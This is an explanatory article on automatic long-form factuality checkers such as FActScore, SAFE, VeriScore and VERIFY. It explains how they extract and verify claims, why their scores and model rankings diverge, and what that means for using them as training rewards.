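# Why long-form factuality metrics score and rank the same models differently, and what this means for using one as a training reward

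## How automatic checkers score a long answer

Long-form factuality is the degree to which a language model's longer answers, such as biographies or multi-paragraph explanations, agree with reliable sources. It is harder to measure than the accuracy of short answers. A question like "In what year did Marie Curie die?" has one correct answer, which a grader can compare with the model's. A page of prose contains dozens of statements, some true and some false, and has no answer key, so the grader has to identify each statement and look it up.

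For *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) collected biographies from three commercial systems, InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, and counted 26 to 41 pieces of information per biography on average. A typical ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 pieces, and about 40% of its sentences mixed pieces that Wikipedia supports with pieces that it does not. Marking a whole answer, or even a sentence, as right or wrong would lose most of this detail. Freelance annotators could check the text piece by piece for about $4 per biography, so checking the 6,500 biographies that the study later scored by machine would have cost about $26,000.

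An automatic checker uses language models and, usually, a search tool to extract the claims from an answer, find evidence, judge each claim and return a score. FActScore appeared in 2023, and SAFE, VeriScore and VERIFY followed in 2024. These checkers share a basic design but often give different results. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for the same model that differ by as much as 30 points between checkers, and the checkers also rank the models differently.

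### One answer, four steps

Suppose someone asks a model for a short biography of Marie Curie, and the model replies: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won Nobel Prizes in both physics and chemistry, and her story should inspire every young scientist. She died in Paris in 1934."

The first step is extraction, in which a language model receives the answer with instructions and usually some worked examples, and rewrites it as a list of claims. A claim is the unit the checker judges, and is called an "atomic fact", "verifiable claim" or "content unit" depending on the paper. The second step is retrieval, in which the checker looks up each claim in a fixed source such as Wikipedia or queries a search engine. In the third step, a language model compares each claim with the evidence and gives a verdict. A fine-grained checker might produce the following.

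| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | Birthplace: Warsaw | Supported |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867. | Date of birth: 7 November 1867 | Supported |
| She won a Nobel Prize in physics. | Shared the 1903 prize | Supported |
| She won a Nobel Prize in chemistry. | Won the 1911 prize | Supported |
| Her story should inspire every young scientist. | None; this is an opinion | Unsupported |
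| She died in Paris. | Died at a sanatorium in the French Alps | Unsupported |
| She died in 1934. | Date of death: 4 July 1934 | Supported |

The last step, aggregation, turns the verdicts into one number. The simplest choice is factual precision, the number of supported claims S divided by the number of counted claims T. Here S is 5 and T is 7, so precision is 71%. With the same answer and evidence, a checker that excludes the opinion as unverifiable counts only six claims, so precision rises to 83%.

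*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) runs four checkers side by side. It says they all split an answer into claims and verify them, but differ in the size of the claims, the source of evidence and the method of verification. *EAVer* (2026) criticizes fixed pipelines for handling each claim in isolation, which repeats searches when claims are closely related. In the example, the two claims about Curie's birth would trigger two searches for what is probably the same page.

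### Checkers and prompt sets

The answers that a checker scores depend on the prompt set, which is the collection of questions that researchers put to the models. A prompt set is separate from a checker, but their names are easy to confuse. For example, "FActScore" is the name of a checker, and people also use it for the prompt set in the same paper. Those prompts request biographies of 183 people for the human study and another 500 for the automatic one. LongFact is only a prompt set, with 2,280 questions that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics. Jerry Wei and colleagues published it in 2024 with their checker, SAFE. FactBench is also a prompt set. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues drew its 1,000 prompts, on 150 topics, from a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, and introduced their checker, VERIFY, in the same paper.

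Researchers combine checkers and prompt sets freely. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results for LongFact and FActScore but uses only their prompts. The checker is OpenAI's own model o3, which lists the claims relevant to the prompt, checks them in batches of ten with a browsing tool and marks each one true, false or unsure. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) scores answers to the FActScore biography prompts with VeriScore. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) applies VeriScore to six prompt sets, including LongFact, FactBench and the biographies. A result such as "70% on FactBench" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which checker was used.

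### The main pipelines

FActScore splits an answer into atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information. Its checker tests whether a chosen source supports each fact, not whether the fact is true of the world. For biographies, Min and colleagues chose English Wikipedia as the source. An answer's score is its factual precision, the share of its facts that the source supports. A model's score is the average precision over the prompts it answered, so refusals are not counted. Min and colleagues assume that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally and that the source does not contradict itself. They used biographies because these come fairly close to meeting those conditions.

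In the human version of FActScore, annotators had a third label, "irrelevant", for facts that did not belong in the biography. When a model was asked about John Estes and wrote a sentence about the actor William Estes instead, annotators gave every fact in that sentence this label. Irrelevant facts still lower the score because they count in the denominator. ChatGPT answered 85.8% of the prompts, and its supported share was 50.0% when refusals were counted as a separate category. Dividing 50.0% by 85.8% gives the published score of 58.3%, which is only possible if irrelevant facts are included in the total.

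The automatic version has just two verdicts. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, who rebuilt it with open models, give a useful account of how the original code runs:

1. The code splits the answer into sentences.
2. For each sentence it picks similar worked examples and adds them to a prompt, and InstructGPT writes out the atomic facts.
3. A retriever takes the person's name and the atomic fact and fetches the five most relevant Wikipedia passages.
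4. A second language model reads the passages and the fact, followed by the question "True or False?", and the code looks for the first "True" or "False" in the output.
5. The score is the share of facts that came out as "True".

Min and colleagues also offer a stricter variant, which hides the words of a fact one at a time and estimates from a text corpus how likely each hidden word is. It accepts the fact only if this test and the answer to the true-or-false question both support it.

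FActScore searches for evidence only in the Wikipedia page of the person in question. This keeps the search simple and makes a claim such as "She died in Paris" easy to check, because it is clear from the page who "she" is. It also limits the method to questions that have such a page. To run FActScore on ordinary chatbot prompts, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues had to match each claim to the five closest Wikipedia topics instead. The FActScore figures in their comparison come from this adapted version, which may account for some of the difference from other checkers' scores.

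SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) checks claims against Google Search results instead of a single Wikipedia page. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) examines its pipeline in detail. SAFE extracts claims with FActScore's prompt, almost unchanged except for a brief task description at the start. Because a search for "She died in Paris" would not identify the person, SAFE then uses a language model to revise every claim so that it makes sense alone, as in "Marie Curie died in Paris". It uses the model again to filter out claims that aren't relevant enough to check, searches Google for the rest, and has the model label them according to the results.

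If the relevance check removed the opinion from the Curie answer, SAFE would score the answer 83%, while FActScore scores it 71%. The added steps are slow because each one calls a language model for each claim. Song and colleagues estimate that 100 claims take 35 minutes with GPT-4 when nothing runs in parallel. Wei and colleagues also proposed F1@K, a metric that rewards coverage along with precision, which VeriScore later adopted.

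VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. Song and colleagues designed it this way because, they argue, both predecessors extract everything, including opinions, advice and hypotheticals, and then count unverifiable statements against the model. They define a verifiable claim as a single event or state, with whatever details, such as time and place, a reader needs to identify it. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." is therefore one claim, although FActScore would probably split it into several atomic facts.

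VeriScore's extractor processes the answer one sentence at a time. Along with each sentence, it receives up to three sentences before it, up to one after it, and the question if the text answers one. This context lets the extractor replace pronouns with names as it extracts claims, so VeriScore needs no separate revision step. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query. The judge receives up to ten results, each with a title, a short snippet and a link, and accepts the claim only if the results support every part of it and contradict none.

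A claim can also be contradicted or inconclusive. Song and colleagues merged these two outcomes into one verdict, "unsupported", because human annotators found only 9 contradicted claims among 320.

For the final score, VeriScore combines precision with recall. Recall is S divided by K, up to a maximum of 1, where K is the number of supported claims that counts as enough. F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two:

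F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer with no supported claims scores zero. Song and colleagues set K separately for each kind of question, using the median number of claims in the models' answers. K was 26 for biographies and 32 for LongFact.

VeriScore would score the Curie answer quite differently. The extractor would probably produce four claims: the birth in Warsaw in 1867, the two prizes, and the death in Paris in 1934. The last claim fails because the place is wrong, even though the year is right. Precision is then 3/4, recall is 3/26 and F1@K is 0.20. Most of the drop from 71% is because the answer is short, and F1@K favours longer answers.

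VERIFY is also meant to separate checkable content from the rest, but it does so by sorting. A language model breaks the answer into content units and labels each by type, such as Fact, Claim, Instruction, Question or Meta Statement (a remark about the answer itself, such as a disclaimer). Only Facts and Claims go on to the next step. Facts are objective statements, while Claims, in VERIFY's narrower use of the word, are statements that may be subjective or depend on context.

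An example in the prompt compares two graphics cards. It labels the statement that one card has a memory bandwidth of 360 GB/s a Fact, and "The difference is relatively small" a Claim. This Claim is useless as a search query, so the next step rewrites it to name the two cards and the property being compared. The model receives the whole answer when it does this rewriting, whereas VeriScore's extractor receives only a few sentences around the one it is processing.

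The model also searches more persistently, writing a query, reading the results and writing a better query for up to five rounds. It then reasons through the collected evidence and labels the statement "supported", "unsupported" or "undecidable". "Supported" has its usual meaning, but "unsupported" is narrower than in the other checkers and means that the evidence contradicts the statement. "Undecidable" means that the evidence does not settle the matter. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used the same open-weight model, Llama3-70B-Instruct, for each of these tasks.

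They compute two numbers from the verdicts. To compare models they use factual precision, with undecidable units in the denominator. To select difficult prompts for FactBench they use a hallucination score:

H = (unsupported + 0.5 × undecidable) / √(all checked units)

VERIFY would probably classify the opinion about Curie's story as a Claim and then label it undecidable. With one unsupported and one undecidable unit out of seven, precision would be 71% and the hallucination score about 0.57. The precision happens to match FActScore's, but VERIFY gives the false statement and the opinion different labels.

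Factcheck-GPT is often compared with these checkers. It also splits an answer into claims, makes them self-contained and searches Google, and its full version corrects the errors it finds. Its claims tend to be coarser, often whole sentences containing several facts. When the search returns nothing useful, it relies on the language model's internal knowledge, whereas VERIFY would label such a claim undecidable.

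| Checker | Unit | Evidence | Verdicts | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Atomic fact | Five passages from the subject's Wikipedia page | Supported, not supported | Precision, averaged over answered prompts |
| SAFE | Atomic fact, revised to stand alone | Google Search | Supported, not supported, irrelevant | Precision or F1@K |
| VeriScore | Verifiable claim (one event or state) | Up to ten Google results | Supported, unsupported | F1@K |
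| VERIFY | Content unit of type Fact or Claim | Google Search, up to five rounds of queries | Supported, unsupported, undecidable | Precision; hallucination score for choosing prompts |
| Factcheck-GPT | Claim, often a full sentence | Google Search, then the model's own knowledge | True, not enough evidence, false | Precision in the FactBench comparison |

The verdict categories in the table do not fully match across checkers, so *DeepFact* (2026) had to merge "contradictory" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported" before it could compare several of them.

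The same checker can also run on different models. One version of VeriScore prompts GPT-4 and GPT-4o, a cheaper one uses small fine-tuned models, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5. Newer checkers mostly try to save time. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes VeriFastScore, which trains one model to extract and verify all claims in roughly a single pass, and FaStFact, which skips the evidence search when its model is already confident about a claim.

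### From score to reward

A checker's score can also serve as a training reward, a number that training pushes a model's answers to increase. In offline training, researchers score a set of answers beforehand. Chen and colleagues, for instance, sampled ten answers to each prompt, scored them with VeriScore and looked for the pair with the widest gap in precision, requiring a gap above 0.1 and lengths that differed by no more than about a tenth. This produced 3,700 pairs of a better and a worse answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The pairs stay fixed while the model changes, so they may come to resemble its current answers less and less, as Amatya and colleagues note. Online training avoids this by having the model write several new answers at each step. The checker scores them immediately, and the update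 favours those with higher scores. Online training therefore needs a fast checker. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that computing a reward takes 198 seconds with FActScore and 235 seconds with VeriScore when the operations run one after another, but about 11 seconds with either when they run in parallel. Chen and colleagues' own parallel version of VeriScore cut the time per answer from about two minutes to less than five seconds.

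## How far scores and rankings diverge

Two checkers can differ on the same answers in three ways. One may give higher scores than the other, such as 80% rather than 60% for the same answer. They may rank the models in a different order. One may also accept a claim that the other rejects.

Differences in scores and differences in rankings can occur separately. If one checker always scores models 20 points higher than another, their scores differ but their rankings are identical. Two checkers can also give the same score while disagreeing on many individual claims. For example, if an answer contains ten claims and each checker accepts seven, both report 70%, but they may have accepted only four of the same claims and disagreed on the other six.

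How a score is used determines which disagreements between metrics matter. Reporting that "75% of this model's claims are supported" relies on the score's absolute value. Choosing between two models requires only their ranking, and correcting an answer requires the verdicts on its claims.

### Four checkers on the same models

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used FActScore, SAFE, Factcheck-GPT and VERIFY to score four models' answers to the FactBench prompts. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 405B. Newer models have since replaced these 2024 models, so their scores are now useful mainly as evidence about the checkers.

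FactBench sorts its prompts into three tiers (532 Hard, 332 Moderate and 136 Easy) according to which chatbot originally received them. Hard prompts come from conversations with the strongest models in the source data, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, and Easy prompts from conversations with weaker ones, such as Vicuna-13B. Within each tier, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues kept the prompts whose original answers had the worst hallucination scores under VERIFY.

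These are the results for the Hard tier, as factual precision in percent:

| Model | FActScore | SAFE | Factcheck-GPT | VERIFY | Gap between checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.09 | 67.42 | 87.43 | 75.65 | 30.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.51 | 64.74 | 84.08 | 73.78 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.27 | 65.82 | 82.82 | 70.07 | 25.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.81 | 64.81 | 83.77 | 68.59 | 27.0 |
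| Gap between models | 1.8 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 7.1 | |

A model's score differs by 26 to 30 points depending on the checker, far more than the 2 to 7 points that separate models scored by the same checker. The gap between checkers is slightly wider on the Moderate tier, where it reaches 31.6 points for GPT-4o, and narrower on the Easy tier, at 20 to 23 points.

For every model in every tier, FActScore gives the lowest score, followed by SAFE, VERIFY and Factcheck-GPT. The tiers differ greatly in difficulty, and all four checkers give each model its lowest score on the Hard tier and its highest on the Easy tier.

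The offset between two checkers' scores varies by model, so subtracting a constant cannot reconcile the scores. GPT-4o scores 18.6 points higher under VERIFY than under FActScore, and Gemini 18.3 points higher, but the smaller Llama gains only 12.8 points and the larger one 11.8. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues attribute the larger Llama's low score to subjective wording that VERIFY labels undecidable. The offset varies by almost 7 points across the four models, which is enough to reorder them because their FActScore results all lie within 1.8 points of each other.

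### Comparing the rankings

From best to worst, the four Hard-tier rankings are:

- FActScore: Llama 70B, GPT-4o, Llama 405B, Gemini
- SAFE: GPT-4o, Llama 70B, Llama 405B, Gemini
- Factcheck-GPT: GPT-4o, Gemini, Llama 405B, Llama 70B
- VERIFY: GPT-4o, Gemini, Llama 70B, Llama 405B

Gemini ranks last under FActScore and SAFE but second under Factcheck-GPT and VERIFY. GPT-4o ranks first under every checker except FActScore, where it scores 0.18 points below the smaller Llama.

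Kendall's tau expresses the agreement between two rankings as one number. It compares the models two at a time. A pair counts as concordant if both rankings put the same model ahead, and as discordant if they do not:

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed rankings, and 0 when the rankings agree on half the pairs of models. Four models make six pairs, and the table below gives the higher-scoring model in each.

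| Pair | FActScore | SAFE | Factcheck-GPT | VERIFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| GPT-4o, Llama 70B | Llama 70B | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| GPT-4o, Llama 405B | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Gemini, Llama 70B | Llama 70B | Llama 70B | Gemini | Gemini |
| Gemini, Llama 405B | Llama 405B | Llama 405B | Gemini | Gemini |
| Llama 70B, Llama 405B | Llama 70B | Llama 70B | Llama 405B | Llama 70B |

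FActScore and VERIFY agree on the first, third and last rows and disagree on the other three, so tau is (3 − 3)/6 = 0. FActScore and Factcheck-GPT agree on two pairs and disagree on four, so tau is (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33. FActScore and SAFE disagree only on GPT-4o against the smaller Llama, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

The same calculation gives 0.67 for Factcheck-GPT with VERIFY, 0.33 for SAFE with VERIFY and 0 for SAFE with Factcheck-GPT. All four checkers agree on the order of only two of the six model pairs, and they rank GPT-4o higher in both.

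Tau varies by tier. FActScore and SAFE rank the models in the same order on the Moderate tier (a tau of 1), but their tau is only 0.33 on the Easy tier. The tau between FActScore and VERIFY is 0 on the Hard tier, 0.33 on the Moderate tier and −0.67 on the Easy tier.

### Could the reversals be chance?

Some of the high tau values are probably due to chance. With only four models, tau can take just seven values. Of the 24 possible orders of four models, one matches a given ranking exactly and three differ from it by a single pair, so two unrelated rankings would reach a tau of 0.67 or more one time in six. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, call correlation analysis unreliable for their own data, which have at most six systems per dataset.

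The gaps between models are also small, and the published table has no confidence intervals. If we assume, for illustration, that the precision of individual answers has a standard deviation of 20 points, then with 532 prompts the difference between two models' averages would have a rough 95% margin of ±2.4 points. The true margin may be smaller, because the models answer the same prompts and some prompts are harder for all of them. Even so, FActScore's 0.18-point gap between GPT-4o and the smaller Llama is too small to rank them reliably. On the Easy tier, which has 136 prompts, the margin would be about ±4.8 points, and FActScore's top three models lie within 0.33 points of each other. The −0.67 on that tier is therefore partly due to chance.

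Rerunning an evaluation can also change a score. Amatya and colleagues evaluated one model twice with SAFE on 64 LongFact prompts, and the two scores differed by 1.5 points. That is nearly as large as the gap between the highest and lowest of the four models' scores under FActScore.

The reversals that involve Gemini are harder to dismiss. The three tiers contain different prompts, so they serve as three separate tests. Here is Gemini's lead over the larger Llama in each of them, in points:

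| Checker | Hard | Moderate | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | −1.3 | −1.3 | −4.7 |
| SAFE | −0.1 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Factcheck-GPT | +0.3 | +1.4 | −1.7 |
| VERIFY | +5.2 | +3.0 | +3.3 |

FActScore ranks Gemini below both Llama models in every tier, and VERIFY ranks it above both in every tier. SAFE gives the same order as FActScore each time, though by margins too small to mean much on their own, and Factcheck-GPT's order reverses on the Easy tier. The difference between FActScore and VERIFY on Gemini and the Llama models therefore seems real, but the order of GPT-4o and the smaller Llama under FActScore changes from tier to tier and is probably noise.

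Gemini also declined more prompts than the other models did, including nearly 10% of those in the Hard tier. Declined prompts don't count towards precision, so Gemini's score covers a somewhat different set of prompts and is harder to compare with the other models' scores. This doesn't explain why the checkers rank Gemini differently, because they all score the same Gemini answers.

### The checkers did not run on the same language model

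A checker's results depend on its backbone, the language model that carries out the steps, as well as on its design. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues ran FActScore, SAFE and Factcheck-GPT on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but VERIFY on Llama3-70B-Instruct. Any difference between VERIFY and the rest may therefore come from the backbone, the design or both.

Differences in backbone can't explain the largest disagreements, however, because FActScore and Factcheck-GPT used the same backbone and still had the 30-point gap and the lowest tau on the Hard tier. VERIFY's Llama backbone also shows no sign of bias towards Llama models, since VERIFY ranks the two Llama models last.

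More recent work suggests that the backbone matters a great deal. *ElementCheck* tested VeriScore and FaStFact with several backbones and measured what share of the sentences that needed checking received a verdict. With GPT-4o-mini, VeriScore covered 73.5% of them on average and FaStFact 44.1%. With GPT-5.1, VeriScore's coverage fell to 55.9% and FaStFact's rose to 73.8%. The newer backbone reversed the order of the two checkers, so VeriScore results from different years may not be comparable even when the code is the same.

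### The prompts came from VERIFY

The choice of prompts may also have affected the comparison. VERIFY's hallucination score counts undecidable statements as well as false ones, so a prompt could qualify for FactBench either because it caused models to make errors or because VERIFY was strict or found little evidence on the web. FactBench probably contains more prompts of the second kind than a random sample of conversations would.

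Selecting prompts this way would tend to lower VERIFY's scores relative to the other checkers'. It may also help explain why the models are 7.1 points apart under VERIFY but closer together under the other checkers. The effect should be limited because the selection used answers from older models, not the four in the table. Even so, a prompt set chosen by SAFE's scores could have produced different results.

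Fatahi Bayat and colleagues point out that VERIFY is the only one of the four checkers to rank the models in the same order on all three tiers. This sounds like a sign of reliability. But their larger leaderboard adds Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+ and Mistral Large 2, all scored with VERIFY, and the order is no longer stable:

| Rank | Hard | Moderate | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o (75.65) | GPT-4o (80.72) | Mistral Large 2 (92.00) |
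| 2 | Mistral Large 2 (75.19) | Command R+ (80.71) | Command R+ (91.65) |
| 3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (74.95) | Mistral Large 2 (79.97) | GPT-4o (91.63) |
| 4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (73.78) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (79.92) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (89.86) |
| 5 | Command R+ (73.15) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (78.02) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (89.61) |
| 6 | Llama 3.1 70B (70.07) | Llama 3.1 70B (75.76) | Llama 3.1 70B (89.30) |
| 7 | Llama 3.1 405B (68.59) | Llama 3.1 405B (75.05) | Llama 3.1 405B (86.57) |

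On the larger leaderboard, Command R+ rises from fifth on the Hard tier to second on the other two, and Claude falls from third to fifth. Kendall's tau is 0.71 between the Hard and Moderate rankings and 0.52 between the Hard and Easy rankings. Most of the movement is among the top five models, which score within 3 points of each other in every tier. The two Llama models stay at the bottom throughout. The original four models kept their order partly because their VERIFY scores happened to be far apart.

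Even the bottom two models trade places when ranked by VERIFY's hallucination score instead of precision. On the Moderate tier, the larger Llama scores 0.70 and the smaller one 0.71, where lower is better. In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran twelve models through a single checker and likewise found that the models with the highest precision did not necessarily cover the most relevant facts.

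### Disagreement on single claims

Two checkers can give the same average score while accepting different claims, so testing whether they agree requires having both judge the same list. Godbole and Jia did this with five verifiers, which are language models that perform only the third step of a checker, deciding whether a document supports a claim. All five received the same claims and documents, so differences in extraction or search could not affect the result.

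The two best verifiers were GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a much smaller open-weight model. They were almost equally accurate overall, but they often rejected different claims. Godbole and Jia divided the number of claims both rejected by the number at least one rejected. The result was below 50% on 5 of 14 datasets and below 65% on 9. A developer looking for a model's typical mistakes would get a rather different list from each verifier.

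The verifiers also differed in how high their scores were. On one collection of summaries, GPT-4-turbo underestimated the remaining room for improvement by 12.3 points, while another verifier with the same overall accuracy overestimated it by 11.2. Their estimates for the same claims and evidence were more than 23 points apart because GPT-4-turbo mostly erred by accepting too many claims and the other verifier by rejecting too many. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference.

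Godbole and Jia's results on ranking are more reassuring. They compared systems in pairs and checked whether each verifier matched the human labels on which system, if either, was better by a statistically significant margin. GPT-4-turbo got 26% of the pairs wrong and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B got 20% wrong. Every error was either a missed significant difference or one that the human labels did not support. No verifier found a significant difference in the opposite direction from one in the human labels.

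It is unclear how far this carries over to FactBench. Its four checkers extract their own claims and mostly find their own evidence, so they can diverge in more ways than five verifiers given identical inputs. The reversed rankings may come mainly from those earlier steps. However, nobody has published a significance test for the reversals, and some might not be statistically significant.

Complete checkers also disagree on single claims. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) compares FActScore and SAFE with human verdicts on 786 facts from biographies. SAFE matched the human majority on 664 facts (84.48%) and FActScore on 550 (69.97%). SAFE therefore judged at least 114 facts correctly that FActScore did not, so the two checkers gave different verdicts on at least 14.5% of the facts. The share is probably higher, because FActScore may have been right on some of the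 facts that SAFE got wrong.

Even a checker built to imitate another does not reproduce its verdicts exactly. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) trained VeriFastScore, a single-pass model, on VeriScore's claims and labels, then ran both checkers on the same answers. The two gave the same verdict on about 66% of the claims and opposite verdicts on 17.6%, while VeriFastScore failed to extract another 15%. The checkers therefore disagreed on roughly one in five of the claims they both extracted.

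VeriFastScore and VeriScore give different verdicts partly because VeriFastScore searches with whole sentences from the answer instead of extracted claims. Only 17% of the web addresses from VeriScore's searches also appeared in VeriFastScore's results. But when Rajendhran and colleagues supplied evidence from claim-level searches instead, 15.5% of the verdicts still differed.

The two checkers' scores correlated at 0.80 for individual answers and 0.94 for whole models, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out when averaged over many answers. On 100 prompts, the checkers ranked the models similarly, with a few differences in order, and both put the closed models clearly ahead of the open-weight ones. One of these checkers was trained on the other's output, so checkers with different designs would probably agree less on individual answers.

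Models are easier to rank consistently on short answers. For questions with a known answer, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports that models ranked the same whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only judge or part of a panel with o3 and Grok 4. The judges only had to compare each response with the correct answer. Individual verdicts can still change. When Amatya and colleagues regraded the short-answer test TruthfulQA with a second judge, up to a third of the labels changed, but the two models that had done much worse than the rest still did.

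### One checker on different prompts

Rankings also change with the prompts, even when the checker stays the same. Song and colleagues used VeriScore to rank 16 models on six prompt sets, with 50 prompts from each. The sets were LongFact, the biographies, Reddit questions asking for simple explanations (ELI5), Reddit questions about history (AskHistorians), requests to continue passages from recent non-fiction (FreshBooks), and prompts from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared (ShareGPT).

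The table gives the F1@K scores, multiplied by 100, for GPT-4o and a far smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. The last column gives Kendall's tau between the ranking of all 16 models on that prompt set and their ranking by average score.

| Prompt set | GPT-4o | Mistral 7B | Tau with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 86.7 | 72.0 | 0.78 |
| Biographies | 56.7 | 30.0 | 0.83 |
| ELI5 | 71.7 | 58.8 | 0.82 |
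| AskHistorians | 61.4 | 41.2 | 0.73 |
| FreshBooks | 70.9 | 52.4 | 0.73 |
| ShareGPT | 51.5 | 54.8 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o scores 30 points lower on the biographies than on LongFact, a difference as large as the gap between checkers on FactBench. It ranks first among the 16 models on five of the six prompt sets. On ShareGPT, Mistral 7B ranks first and GPT-4o ties for fifth.

Sixteen models make 120 pairs, so these values of tau are more informative than those for four models. A tau of 0.83 means that the two rankings disagree on about 10 pairs, and 0.56 means about 26. These values overstate how alike the prompt sets are, because each set is compared with an average that includes it. Tau between the biography and ShareGPT rankings, calculated directly from the published scores, is only 0.39, with 36 pairs in opposite order.

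Seven models scored within 3.4 points of each other on ShareGPT. Mistral 7B scored 3.3 points higher than GPT-4o, but this doesn't show that it was more truthful in ordinary conversation. With 50 prompts and the same assumed standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error for a difference between two models would be almost 8 points, so Mistral's lead could easily be luck. GPT-4o's lead is 13 to 27 points on the other prompt sets, and its disappearance on ShareGPT does need explaining.

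A likely reason is that many ShareGPT prompts call for few facts. Song and colleagues counted 0.92 verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's answers to ShareGPT prompts, compared with 2.24 for LongFact. They also set K at 11 for ShareGPT, about a third of the LongFact value, so an answer needs far fewer supported claims to reach full recall.

Answer length also affects scores. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 56.0 across the six prompt sets, while the November version averaged 43.5. Song and colleagues attribute the drop to shorter answers, about 9 sentences instead of 16. Some of the differences between prompt sets may therefore reflect how much each model writes for a given type of question rather than how often it is wrong.

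The choice of language can similarly favour one group of developers over another. In *MAD-Fact*, Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025) used one checker to score nine models on LongFact and on LongHalluQA, a set of 2,746 questions in Chinese. Chinese models did better on the Chinese questions.

A prompt set can also change while keeping its name. Amatya and colleagues set out to reproduce FactAlign, an earlier training method, using a version of LongFact with questions generated in 2026 instead of 2024. Absolute scores for models with identical weights shifted by about 19 points. The researchers attribute the shift to the new version, although the published and repeated evaluations may also have differed in other ways, such as the search system.

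When Amatya and colleagues scored FactAlign's released model and the original model together, on the same 190 prompts and with the same judge, the trained model scored 2.7 points higher (95% interval 1.3 to 4.2). Comparing a new score with one published in 2024 would have hidden this improvement, because the shift between the two scores is seven times as large.

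## What counts as a claim

Every checker first turns an answer into a list of claims. The length of this list is the denominator of factual precision, so two checkers that search the same sources and judge evidence equally well can still report different scores. FActScore, VeriScore and VERIFY each define a claim differently.

FActScore defines an atomic fact as a statement that conveys one piece of information, but it doesn't specify how small a piece should be. When Min and colleagues asked people to revise the atomic facts that InstructGPT had written, the annotators split facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) split text much more finely in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*. They gave a language model worked examples based on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, in which every atomic fact is a property of one thing or a relation between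 two. Their examples break the astronaut Michael Collins's date of birth into three claims, including "Michael Collins was born on the 31st day of a month."

VeriScore extracts verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state. These claims are often longer than atomic facts, but not always. One example in its extraction prompt splits a sentence about the sweet potato's "large, starchy, sweet-tasting tuberous roots" and their use as a vegetable into five claims, one for each adjective and one for the use.

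VERIFY's content unit is the broadest of the three, since it can be any piece of the answer, even a question or an instruction.

### Opinions and pronouns

Song and colleagues found the opinion "I am 1000% better" and the anecdote "My grandpa assembled a TV" among the claims that SAFE extracted. A website is unlikely to confirm either, so both would lower precision, although neither is a factual error that a reader would care about. VeriScore's prompt excludes both. VERIFY would probably label the opinion undecidable, which also lowers precision.

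Even biographies contain opinions. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI's biographies and classed five as subjective. In one case, PerplexityAI had copied a journalist's praise of the actor Chadwick Boseman from Wikipedia and presented it as fact. Subjective statements also accounted for 21% of the facts that two annotators labeled differently.

Pronouns in claims cause trouble only for checkers that search the web. FActScore extracts "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of Lanny Flaherty. The claim is clear enough when checked against Flaherty's Wikipedia page, but it is useless as a web query.

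An example in VeriScore's prompt shows how the extractor should handle a sentence that contains both a pronoun and a hypothetical. The sentence quotes the basketball player Kevin Garnett as saying "you can't get your youth back", followed by speculation about how his career might have gone with another team. The correct output is the single claim that Kevin Garnett said those words.

A claim can contain a name and still be uncheckable. VeriScore's extractor also produced "Martha had passed away", which human annotators found too general to verify.

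### Claims that lose meaning when split

Some sentences assert a connection between two facts. Song and colleagues give the example that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker could split this into two claims, one about the victory and one about the reputation, but evidence for both would not show that the victory strengthened his reputation.

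Suppose the search results confirm the victory and the reputation but don't mention a connection. A checker that keeps the sentence whole scores it 0 out of 1 because part of it is unsupported. A checker that extracts only the victory and the reputation scores it 2 out of 2. If the checker adds a third claim for the connection, the score is 2 out of 3. The same sentence and evidence can yield 0%, 67% or 100%.

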